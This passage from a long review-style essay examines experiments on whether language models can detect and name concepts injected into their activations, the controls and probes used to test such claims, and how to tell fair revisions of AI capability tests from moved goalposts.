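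Lederman and Mahowald did not measure how often steering alone would produce the right word, but Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) did in *Did I See It or Think It?*, using models that also accept images. They showed Gemma-3-27B a plain grey image and injected a concept. When they asked about injected thoughts, the model reported and named the concept without claiming to see it on 31.3% of trials. When they asked for the first word that came to mind, with the same injection, it gave the concept on only 3.3%. It raised 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. They chose the layer and strength using 50 concepts, then tested 100 others. By a slightly looser measure, the success rate was 38% on the first set and 33% on the second, so choosing the best setting had inflated the result only a little.

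Gemma is therefore a serious counterexample to the view that correct names come only from steering. But the baseline depends on how the prompt is worded. Lederman and Mahowald found that, with no injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word and 2% when asked for the first word that comes to mind. A closer comparison would be to ask Gemma to *make up* an injected thought and name it, so that both prompts call for the same kind of word.

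The ability also seems narrow. Gemma's success rate fell from 35% to 3% when the image showed an object. None of the four other models that could follow the comparison prompt named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, seemed to notice injections, reporting a thought on 61% of trials with a concept vector, 9% with a random vector and none without an injection, but it named the concept only 3% of the time.

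### Injected states and manipulated text

A model that reports an injected thought might be responding to anything odd in its situation, not to injections in particular. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, such as sushi. When the only choices were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma-3-27B behaved much as Claude had, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also often reported an injection when the prompt had been manipulated instead.

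That mistake is excusable when no option fits, so Singh and colleagues added "manipulated prompt" as a third choice. The models still could not tell the manipulated prompts from the injections. Llama performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Gemma mostly chose "nothing". They reported the layers and strengths at which each model did best, so the choice of settings cannot explain the models' failure.

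However, the three-way question itself may have been too hard for the models. They also failed to choose "manipulated prompt" when it was the right answer, which a model could do without access to its own states, just by reading a sentence in the prompt about being obsessed with sushi. A simple check would be to leave out the injections and ask the models only whether a prompt contained such a sentence.

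The test also requires a model to identify the cause of what it notices. A person can feel dizzy without knowing whether the cause is a fever or a fairground ride. Lindsey's own experiment on separating thoughts from text gave a more favourable result. In it, Lindsey injected a concept while Claude read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what it was thinking about. All the Claude models did well above chance, so they were not simply mistaking the injection for part of the text, although steering could still explain how they named the thought.

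Singh and colleagues also examined evidence that involves no injection. Li Ji-An and colleagues had given models sentences about everyday conduct and labelled each sentence according to the model's own activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the models could predict the labels of new sentences, which seemed to show that they were monitoring their activations. But for one type of label, a simple classifier that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, did about as well. For the other type, the labels closely followed whether the conduct was ethical. When Singh and colleagues broke that link by shuffling the ethical judgements behind the labels, the models' accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the more common label.

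The classifier outperformed Llama 3 70B in a related test by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues about whether a model relies on its own knowledge or on a false statement in the prompt. Given only two names, such as France and Rome, the classifier predicted one set of labels with 50% accuracy, compared with 46% for Llama. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 42%.

These tests provide little evidence of self-monitoring, because classifiers with no access to the model's later activations matched the supposed self-reports. The shuffled labels are weaker evidence against self-monitoring, because they correspond to an arbitrary pattern of activations, which a model might be unable to report even if it could report more meaningful ones. Neither result counts against concept injection, where the text is the same with and without the injection, so a classifier that sees only the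 text can do no better than chance.

### Eight small models at chance

Ferrara's large test of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, described earlier, gave the most precise negative result, an AUROC of about 0.5007. A smaller comparison of all eight of Ferrara's models, with 508 pairs of trials, gave a d′ of 0.00 and a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.04.

Such a result could mean that the changes to the models' activations left no trace, or that the scoring missed correct reports. Ferrara checked both. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to activations, distinguished trials with a change from trials without one 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. It made no errors on the 48 test cases when applied to deeper layers. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report changes, as a positive control. This copy was right on all 100 trials with a change and all 100 without, although the changes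 had not appeared in its training.

The scoring therefore works, and the information is available inside the models. But the trained copy was detecting a random vector that replaced the activations at the first three tokens, whereas the large test of the untrained models scaled existing activations up or down. We don't know whether the two kinds of change are equally easy to notice.

In the comparison of all eight models, the signal did reach one model's stated confidence. Qwen2.5-7B said on every usable trial that nothing had changed, but its confidence in that answer averaged 0.86 when it was true and 0.62 when it was false. The AUROC was 0.647 (interval 0.57 to 0.72). This was the largest of eight such estimates, but even after correcting for that, chance would produce a result this strong only about once in a thousand times. The comparison lacked the usual control of unrelated questions,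 such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so the disturbance might have made Qwen less confident about everything.

Lederman and Mahowald found a similar hidden signal in their much larger models, and they did run the control with unrelated questions. On trials where the models denied detecting anything, the middle layers favoured "yes" over "no" far more than they did without an injection, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Later layers suppressed the difference. On unrelated questions, injections did not increase the preference for "yes" in this way.

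Ferrara also compared each change with a random one to test whether models respond to the particular change or to any disturbance of the same size. The comparison is fair only if both changes affect the model's next-word predictions by the same amount. Ferrara achieved this for Qwen2.5-7B, where the effects differed by about 1%. For Mistral, the random change had about 40% more effect than the intended one, and for the other six models Ferrara matched only the size of the vectors.

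The most interesting exceptions were Phi-4, GLM-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, which reported random changes more often than intended ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reported a change on 58% of trials with a random change and 30% with the intended one. The second rate was no higher than with no change at all. So some small models' answers do respond to some disturbances, even though the models cannot detect the changes that Ferrara set out to test. Asking the models unrelated questions under the same random changes would show whether they had noticed something or had only become more likely to say yes.

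### The completed ledger

| Control | Model | Rival explanation | Result | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection (Lindsey) | Claude Opus 4.1 | always saying yes | no false alarms in 100; about 20% success with injections | about 20 points |
| Unrelated questions (Lindsey) | Claude Opus 4.1 | general push towards "yes" | no more "yes" answers | about 20 points, if the questions were sensitive enough |
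| Unrelated questions, in logits (Hahami and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | general push towards "yes" | almost identical shifts | nothing |
| Finding the disturbed sentence (Hahami and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | general push towards "yes" | 88%, against 10% for guessing | up to 78 points, early layers only |
| Question about another model (Lederman and Mahowald) | Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B | saying yes to any question about injections | equal rates at many layers | a gap at some layers, partly due to prompt length |
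| Question about hands (Lederman and Mahowald) | Qwen3-235B | agreeing to odd claims about itself | 29%, against about 54% for injected thoughts | roughly 25 points |
| First word that comes to mind (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | Gemma-3-27B | steering towards the name | 3%, against 31% when asked about thoughts | 28 points; nothing in four other models |
| Manipulated prompts (Singh and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma-3-27B | noticing anything odd | models confuse them with injections | no sign that they recognise injections in particular |
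| No change to activations (Ferrara) | eight models of up to 15 billion parameters | always saying yes | AUROC about 0.5007 in the largest test | nothing in the answers; a signal in one model's confidence |

Only the first two rows concern Claude, so the table does not show a single 20-point effect shrinking to nothing. To fill in Claude's missing rows, Anthropic would have to ask it about hands and about other models under the same injections. Outside researchers cannot do this because they have no access to Claude's activations.

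The claim that models name injected thoughts by inspecting their internal states has lost most of its support. For Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, a default word and steering explain nearly all the names the models give, both correct and incorrect. Claude's correct names are no longer good evidence either, because nobody has reported how often the same injections would produce those words in answer to a comparable question that doesn't mention injected thoughts. Of the models discussed here, only Gemma-3-27B still shows a clear effect after controls, and that effect has been tested against only one baseline prompt.

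It is still unclear whether models notice a disturbance. Llama 3.1 8B's "yes" answers and Ferrara's results are good evidence against the ability in small models, at least for the changes those studies made. They are weak evidence about Qwen3-235B, which has more than fifteen times as many parameters as any model Ferrara tested. At the layers Lederman and Mahowald picked, Qwen3-235B also reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed to any of the false claims. Its residue of roughly 25 points is the best current evidence for noticing, but they picked those layers with a faulty control. A fairer test would choose the layers using half of the concepts, then use the other half to ask about injected thoughts, hands and another participant in equally short prompts.

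## Explaining what remains

Even a fairer test could only confirm that Qwen3-235B reports injected thoughts about 25 points more often than it agrees that it has hands, without explaining the difference. A critic can try to extend the error theory to cover those points too, while a proponent can look inside the model for the mechanism behind the answers and try to show that it fits the claimed ability. That search may also help the critic, since a model that relies on a cue must have a mechanism for that too.

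### What a complete error theory has to predict

Suppose a critic suspects that the invented model, still at 63% after three controls, picks whichever conclusion repeats a word from the last premise. To turn this suspicion into an explanation, the critic has to count how often this cue appears and how often the conclusion it favors is valid. If only one conclusion repeats such a word in 65% of the questions, and that conclusion is valid in 70% of those, a model that always followed the cue and guessed on the rest would score 45.5% + 17.5% = 63%.

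The theory therefore predicts the size of the residue exactly. But it also predicts which questions the model will get right.

| Conclusion that repeats the word | Share of questions | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the valid one | 45.5% | 100% | 70% |
| Only the invalid one | 19.5% | 0% | 50% |
| Both or neither | 35% | 50% | 61% |

The actual scores also average 63%, but they don't otherwise fit the theory. The model does 20 points better when the cue helps than when it misleads, so the cue has some influence, but that cannot explain why the model scores 61% on questions where the cue gives no help. If the model followed the cue only some of the time, the total should be below 63%, and the score in the bottom row should still be 50%. The critic still has a partial error theory, and now knows which questions to search for another artefact.

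A complete theory also has to predict where the effect will vanish, as Pfungst could with Hans. The theory that an injection pushes a model towards "yes" does this well for Llama 3.1 8B's yes-or-no answers, because it predicts the same push on unrelated questions. It makes the same prediction for Qwen3-235B, but injections did little to push that model towards "yes" on unrelated questions.

### "It only predicts the next word"

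Some critics think they can skip this work because they already know how language models operate. Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for explaining an ability away like this. The debunking explanation must be incompatible with the model having the ability. It must also be a better explanation than the ability, for instance because it assumes less and explains just as much.

The explanation "it only predicts the next word" has trouble meeting the first condition. We can explain a person's answer to a sum by describing neurons or by saying that the person knows arithmetic, and few people think the two explanations conflict. A critic who thinks they do conflict for a language model has to say why models differ from people here. The training objective doesn't explain the difference, because a model can predict the last word of the syllogism about Socrates either by reasoning or by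 recalling a famous example.

The explanation also does badly on the second condition. It assumes less than the claim that the model can reason, but it would have fitted a score of 50% or 100% as well as it fits 63%. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that simplicity should decide only between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and this one predicts nothing. The prediction that the model will fail when somebody alters a familiar question comes from a more specific hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. That hypothesis competes with the ability as an explanation of the score, and an experiment could refute it, so it is the one worth testing.

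Some debunking explanations that appeal to training do better. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that models learn from many descriptions of conscious experience, and that this plausibly fully explains why models produce such descriptions. It probably also explains much of the wording of models' reports of injected thoughts. But it doesn't explain why those reports are more common after an injection, because the text is the same with or without an injection.

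### A default "no"

For a mechanism to support the claimed ability, researchers have to show that changing it changes the model's answers, that it explains where the model succeeds and fails, and that what it computes matches the claim. Lindsey warned that the mechanisms behind Claude's reports might be shallow and narrowly specialised.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B, using 500 concepts. At their main setting, the model reported a thought on about 39% of trials with an injection and on none of the trials without one. They analysed its activations with *transcoders*, which are separately trained networks that break a layer's activity into many *features*, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of input.

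Macar and colleagues found a two-stage process. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features, which they call *evidence carriers*, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each carrier responds to particular kinds of injection. The carriers suppress *gate* features in later layers. The gates push the model towards answering "No", and they are active when there is no injection, so the model denies noticing anything. An injection can weaken the gates enough for the model to say yes.

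Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. Resetting the gates to their values from a run without an injection cut the rate of reports from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from a run with an injection into one without made the model report thoughts that were not there up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" had almost no effect in either test.

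Another experiment counts against the idea that some concept vectors just happen to point towards "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference and then its opposite. If detection depended on a single direction, the model could detect at most one of the two. It detected both for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs.

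This rules out the simplest version of the theory that injections push the model towards "yes", but weakening a general tendency to say "no" would produce much the same answers. Many of the gates are associated with negative answers to many kinds of questions. If Qwen3-235B has similar gates, an injection might weaken them whatever the question, which could explain why it sometimes agreed that it had hands. Researchers could check this in Gemma by measuring the gates during the question about hands. If the gates weakened just as much as during the question about injected thoughts, they could not explain any difference between the answers.

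The account also explains how detection happens better than it predicts which concepts the model will detect. Gemma reported "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none. The most important gate's activity correlated with detection at only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Macar and colleagues could predict 62% of the variation between concepts using thousands of features from the later layers, compared with 44% using the injected vectors alone.

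Chat training appears to create the default "no". Before chat training, Gemma reported a thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% without, so it could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. Reliable detection appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, not when they trained it to imitate sample answers.

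The same training may also have hidden part of the ability. Macar and colleagues suspected that models which learn to refuse requests also learn to deny having thoughts, so they removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations. With a weaker injection than before, reports rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The new rates give a d′ of about 1.8. At the same d′, a model that reported 10.8% of injections would raise a false alarm only about once in 850 trials, so a test could easily record none. Gemma may therefore have been just as good at distinguishing trials with an injection from trials without one before the change, but less likely to say yes.

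Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector that, when added to the model's activations, raised detection by about 75 points on new concepts without causing false alarms. This is weaker evidence about the original model because the training supplied the right answers, although a single vector is unlikely to have added a new mechanism.

### Finding the disturbed position

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. Instead of answering yes or no, the model had to give the label of the disturbed word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not rely on its own earlier words, and no second model had to judge the answers. The labels were digits, letters or number words, in the usual order or shuffled.

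| Model | Correct position (chance 10%) | "None" when nothing changed | Worst label order for "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 73%, shuffled words |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 13%, shuffled digits |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 50%, shuffled words |

The first two columns are averages over the six kinds of label. All three models did far better than chance at finding the position, but they were much less reliable at saying that nothing had changed. With shuffled digits, Llama found 36% of the injections but answered "none" on only 4 of the 30 prompts without one, so it could often locate a change but couldn't reliably tell whether there was one.

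These scores are for unusually easy concepts. Zou and colleagues searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best, then tested it on 100 of them. They used separate prompts for the search and the test, which limits the role of luck, but the models would still score lower on typical concepts.

The selection also makes one of their controls harder to interpret. When they injected random vectors of the same size, the models found the right position at most 7% of the time. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to concepts specifically, not to any large disturbance. But they had chosen the concepts for success and had not chosen the random vectors that way. A fairer comparison would either pick the concepts at random or search for the random vectors that work best.

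To find the mechanism, they studied *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. In each model they selected 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all its heads. The outputs of these gate heads affect whether the model reports a change. One or two *router heads* in a later layer affect which position it names.

Zou and colleagues then swapped the gate heads' outputs between runs with and without an injection. Using outputs from a run without an injection raised Gemma's "none" answers on injected trials from 24% to 81%. Using outputs from an injected run on trials without an injection raised the rate at which Gemma named a position from 12% to 63%. The other two models changed in the same directions. Swapping the outputs of the same number of heads, chosen at random from the same layers, had less effect.

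A further experiment gave the gate heads outputs from an injection at one position, such as the third word, and the router heads outputs from an injection at another, such as the eighth. The models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on only 3% to 5%. Information about position also travels by routes other than the router heads. When Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one word and redirected Gemma's router heads to another, the model named the new position on 36% of trials and the original one on 28%.

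Both studies found a mechanism that holds back a report until there is enough evidence of a change, but in different parts of the model. Macar and colleagues found these gates outside the attention heads, and no single head mattered much. The tasks may explain the difference, because Zou and colleagues disturbed an earlier word, so the model had to carry information from there to the end of the prompt. Both studies built their concept vectors by Lindsey's method, so a flaw in it could have affected both.

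Zou and colleagues' gate heads may still control the answer "none" in general. To test this, one could show the same models ten words and ask which one is a fruit, with "none" as a possible answer. If copying the heads' outputs from a list without fruit into a run on a list with a plum made a model answer "none", the heads would not be specific to disturbances.

### Mechanistic evidence needs controls too

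A claim about a mechanism, like a high test score, can rest on an artefact. Many such claims rely on probes, the simple classifiers Ferrara used to find traces of a change in a model's activations. A probe can succeed because the activations contain the relevant information in a usable form, or because the probe itself has learned the task.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to tell the difference. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be 17 and "run" always 4. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

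A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two scored almost the same on parts of speech, but the first could have relied much more on memorising words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to using the control task as one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but its random label never changes. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which makes it rather different from the real task. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers on the real task, but doesn't establish whether it did.

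*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, still presents selectivity as a baseline and takes a high value to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. Even if they do, the model may not use that information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and compared how often a probe and the model's own answers identified it. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of basic training, before any chat training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

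The probe also got 37.2% on the network before training, when its weights were still random. When Rubin and colleagues shuffled the probe's training labels as a control, it got only 11.3%. A strong disturbance evidently leaves a trace of its position in any network of this design. A model could learn to use that trace without any general ability to inspect its own processing, so finding the disturbed word or sentence is weaker evidence of introspection than it first appears.

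Information that a probe can find may also have little to do with a model's performance. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 language models. They then tested whether each model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than nearly identical ungrammatical ones. Models from which sentence structure was easier to recover did not do significantly better on this test, for any of the three types of probe.

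The study had only 32 models, so it is weak evidence that there is no relationship. The results for the standard type of probe imply a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.57. A more direct comparison better supports Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion. On some of the hardest tests, they checked whether the probe found the one grammatical link that mattered, such as the link between a subject and its verb. The probe's success matched the model's on the same sentence only 40% to 60% of the time.

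Agarwal and colleagues also built a control probe that looked for similarities in word meaning and ignored sentence structure. Its accuracy correlated with the models' performance on one of the grammar tests. If they had run only a grammar probe on that test and found a similar correlation, they could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a grammatical mechanism.

Swapping activations, as Macar, Zou and their colleagues did, is better evidence than a probe because it shows that a part of the model affects the answer. It does not show what that part is for, so the questions about hands and fruit would be useful.

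### Is detecting a disturbance introspection?

Singh and colleagues would not accept the mechanisms found so far as introspection in the strong sense, which they reserve for a *second-order* process, a computation that takes as input a representation of another computation in the same system. It is not enough for a model to base its answer on its own activations, since it also does that when judging whether a film review is favourable. To establish a second-order process, researchers would have to distinguish it from ordinary processing, for example by finding dedicated circuits or characteristic errors, such as right answers given with the wrong confidence. Singh and colleagues consider Macar and colleagues' study a first step, but think its results are consistent with ordinary anomaly detection.

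Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective access. They apply Lindsey's four criteria and think their gate heads satisfy the fourth, which excludes cases where the model translates the change directly into an answer. When they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from an undisturbed run, the models mostly answered "none", even when the router heads supplied a position.

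That experiment shows that a report depends on two signals, which is a fairly weak requirement. A burglar alarm that shows which window is open, but only after somebody has switched it on, also meets it. Ferrara distinguishes a report that represents a change from one that merely results from it, and the alarm example shows how hard that distinction is to apply.

Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could tell Gemma in the prompt that it is obsessed with sushi, as Singh and colleagues did, and measure whether the evidence carriers and gates respond as they do to an injection. They could also disable the gates to see whether the model gets worse at anything else, and test whether the same circuit affects reports of states that nobody injected, such as uncertainty about an answer. Ferrara suggests weakening the changes until they no longer measurably affect the model's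 output. A model that still detected them could not be relying on signs of damage in its answers.

If the circuit turned out to respond to odd prompts as well, Singh and colleagues would have good reason to call it a general anomaly detector. Zou and colleagues could accept every measurement and still describe its reports of internal changes as introspective. The two groups would then be disagreeing about the word "introspection". Singh and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers use it in several senses, and Macar and colleagues say it is unclear how to define the difference between simulated and genuine introspection.

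Researchers can describe the capability without the word, by saying that Gemma-3-27B reports certain injected vectors, at a stated rate, when those vectors suppress features that favour "no". The word matters because people are likely to infer much more from it, for example that the model can faithfully explain its own reasoning. Rubin and colleagues caution against that inference, and none of these experiments tested it.

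## Telling a better test from a moved goalpost

When a model passes a test, a critic may call the test too easy and propose a harder one. When it fails, a proponent may say the claim never covered that sort of question. Either may be right, since a harder test can fix a flaw in the old one and a narrower claim can be more accurate. But people also make such changes because they dislike the result. A *moved goalpost* is a change in what would count as success or failure, made to protect a verdict rather than to improve the test.

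We can seldom see people's motives, so it is better to examine the change. The same questions work for both sides:

1. Did somebody state the new standard before anyone knew the result, or did the old claim already imply it?
2. Does the change deal with a named artefact or, if a proponent makes it, a named auxiliary demand?
3. Would the person proposing it accept either outcome?
4. Does the revised claim predict something new?
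5. Would people pass?

A new standard can be fair even if nobody stated it before the claim was made. Ullman thought of transparent containers only after Kosinski had reported his results, but anyone who understands beliefs should know that Anna can see the ice cream through a transparent container, so the original claim implied passing the new test. A claim about analogies less clearly implies success with a shuffled alphabet, because those problems may also require counting.

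Whether somebody would accept either outcome is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can reason and a 40% chance that it will pass a new test. If a pass would raise the critic's confidence to 60%, a failure has to lower it to 10%, because the two possible later opinions, weighted by how likely they are, must average out at the present one:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

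If a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability, and a pass on a test would not change that estimate, then a failure must not change it either. So a critic who says in advance that a pass would prove nothing cannot count a failure as evidence against the ability. Likewise, a proponent who would explain away any failure on a test cannot count a success as evidence for it.

Asking whether people would pass the same test guards against standards that only machines have to meet, but the comparison has to be fair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people often get instructions and practice trials that models don't. The result also depends on which people take the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes rating each of 18 kinds of capability and knowledge by the share of the whole population who would succeed at a given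 level, because "human-level" otherwise depends on the benchmark and who took it. A test that most people fail can still be fair if the claim is about expert skill.

### The "AI effect"

People who work on AI have complained for decades that critics stop calling an achievement intelligent once a machine manages it. They call this the *AI effect*, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Gilestro recounts its history in *The Mimicry Trap*. Critics dismissed chess as calculation after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go as pattern-matching after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. They later said that professional exams only tested memory. When GPT-4.5 passed Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can be mistaken for a person in conversation, many said the test measured only conversation.

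Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in their *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argue that current models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do, citing conversation, olympiad medals and expert problem-solving. Critics, they say, ask for perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which hardly anyone could deliver. They call hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" dogma.

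In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe a related habit they call the *game of lacks*. A critic says a model cannot have some mental feature because it lacks something the feature requires. For example, Butlin and Viebahn argue that models cannot make assertions because nobody can penalise a system that has no interests of its own. Cappelen and Dever reply to such arguments either that the missing thing isn't necessary, perhaps because some people manage without it, or that the model has it after all.

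They also like to reverse the argument. If the murderer must have owned a gun, and Smith has signed a confession, we should conclude that Smith owned a gun. Likewise, if assertion requires interests and a model plainly makes assertions, it must have interests. As they acknowledge, this works only when the evidence for the starting point, such as Smith's guilt, is stronger than the evidence that the requirement isn't met, but disputes about test scores are usually about the starting point itself.

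The history of AI shows that standards have risen, but not that any particular person raised them unfairly. Suppose ten critics each commit to a different test and never change it. Once a model passes the six easiest tests, six critics concede and stop writing about it, while the other four keep talking about the harder tests. To a reader, the goalposts appear to have moved, although no critic has changed their test. To show that someone moved the goalposts, we need evidence of the standard that person held at two different times.

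The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block published objections to the Turing test around 1980, as Gilestro himself describes. A critic who repeated them after GPT-4.5 passed was therefore not inventing a new standard, unless that critic had called the test decisive until then.

*Summits and Goalposts*, an online essay, defends some of the later changes as responses to *false summits*. A climber who reaches an apparent summit may see higher ground behind it, and passing a test can likewise reveal that it measured the wrong thing. Deep Blue could only play chess, although many people had assumed that a machine able to beat the world chess champion could do much else.

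The essay gives an example from a seminar on whether a chatbot can be a friend. One student had friends she knew only through text, and realised they would be hurt if one of them came to town and didn't get in touch. Nobody had mentioned this expectation before, but it was already part of the friendships. It is still too strict as a requirement for friendship, because a pen-friend who is too ill to travel can be a friend.

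### Revisions that predict something new

The essay uses a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to separate false summits from moved goalposts. Scientists in a *progressive* research programme respond to a failure by revising their hypotheses in ways that predict new facts, while the revisions in a *degenerating* programme only accommodate failures. The essay's examples are, respectively, the astronomers who predicted Neptune and those who had kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits to preserve the view that everything goes round the Earth.

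Its modern example of a progressive programme is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argued that developers can get a high score on an ordinary benchmark by using enough training data. At first, models scored about 5% on the puzzles, while people solved nearly all of them. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024. A second version, with more emphasis on combining rules, appeared in early 2025, and models approached the human level in about a year. The third version, released in March 2026, requires exploring an unfamiliar environment and working out the goal. Early scores were below 1%.

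The essay argues that these changes are fair because each version measures a stated part of a positive theory of intelligence. That is a good defence, especially since Chollet published the theory before models could do the first puzzles. But a low initial score strongly supports the theory only if the theory predicted it. If designers choose puzzles because current models fail them, a low score is guaranteed. Chollet and his colleagues should also say what passing the latest version would show before anyone does it.

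A revision can predict something new and still be wrong. Gershman (2019) points out that Le Verrier used the same reasoning for Vulcan as for Neptune, and at first nobody could have known which was the better revision. Lakatos allowed for this by also requiring some of the new predictions to come true. By that standard, it was a good revision to suggest that GPT-4 did worse on analogies because it had trouble with letter positions. This implied that code for finding the positions would help, and the code did help.

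### How sceptics move the goalposts

A sceptic can make a new demand each time a model succeeds. One reader commenting on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post at the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, suggests comparing models with a person who uses the same energy and space. The older claims about intelligence did not imply this standard, and applying it would not remove any artefact from the results. A model that met it would use less energy and space but would be no better at reasoning.

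Many cases are more mixed. An article from Real World Data Science (2024) discussed *Winograd schemas*, short puzzles such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?" ChatGPT had become much better at them, but the article questioned whether it had acquired common sense, because people still did better on a harder set called WinoGrande. The test was fair because researchers had published it in 2019 and had tried to filter out questions that word associations give away. But the article also predicted that machines would one day beat people at such puzzles, and said this would be just another narrow success. ChatGPT's failure to match people on WinoGrande can't be evidence against common sense if matching them would not have been evidence for it.

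Another way to move the goalpost is to require a control that no system could satisfy. Gilestro says that critics of AI's olympiad results now want problems that are provably absent from the training text, which is nearly impossible to show for a model trained on trillions of words. It is reasonable to worry that a model has memorized the answers, and critics can test for this with questions written after the training ended or with small models whose training text they choose. A critic who also rejects those tests is asking for more than any mathematician could provide, because nobody can list everything a mathematician has read.

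The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous, says that no output alone could establish intelligence, because a large enough table of stored replies could in principle produce the same output. Gilestro answers that such a table would be bigger than the observable universe, and that Llama 3.1 70B takes up 30 to 100 times less space than its training text. This size difference shows that the model cannot have stored everything it read, but it could still have stored the few hundred answers on a particular test.

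Maudlin isn't moving a goalpost, because the objection is old and he says he would also consider how a system works and how it came about. But anyone who takes this view should give little weight to a model's failures on behavioural tests, as well as its successes.

The third move is from "it cannot do this" to "it does not really do this". The psychologist Steven Pinker came close to it in the days of GPT-3, in a debate published as *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*. He doubted that larger models would avoid GPT-3's blunders, then added that "even if they do" it would not show that they were approaching general intelligence. Because he said this in advance, he did not change his standard afterwards, but it also meant that a wrong prediction would not count against his view of general intelligence.

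*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that models have correctly solved open mathematical problems but denies that this shows general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus defends the same position, arguing that real-world flexibility was always central to the idea. If so, the standard is not new. But to make it a usable test, critics would have to choose some tasks that require flexibility and say what they would conclude if a model did them.

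Gilestro's main example is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues. Six models matched expert ratings for 85% to 97% of unreliable news sources, while people without special training did no better than chance. The study still warned of an "illusion of knowledge", and Gilestro objects that it treats success as a deficiency. However, the models' training data may have described the reputations of well-known outlets. This can be tested with new outlets that nobody has written about. If the models did equally well on those, reputation would not explain their success.

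### How proponents move them

A proponent can narrow a claim while keeping its name. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They later argue that requiring a body reflects a bias towards humans. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, objects that some tasks people do involve moving, so the definition seems to have narrowed. Chen and colleagues could reply that movement is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows exceptions. Either reply would be reasonable, but readers need to know which tasks are excluded before they see the scores.

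Proponents can also call every failure a performance slip. Cappelen and Dever warn against the *performance–existence fallacy*, the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks cognitive capacities. They point out that children often give bizarre answers, yet nobody doubts that children have minds. That is a good point about minds in general, but not about particular abilities, since a child who gets every long division problem wrong probably can't do long division.

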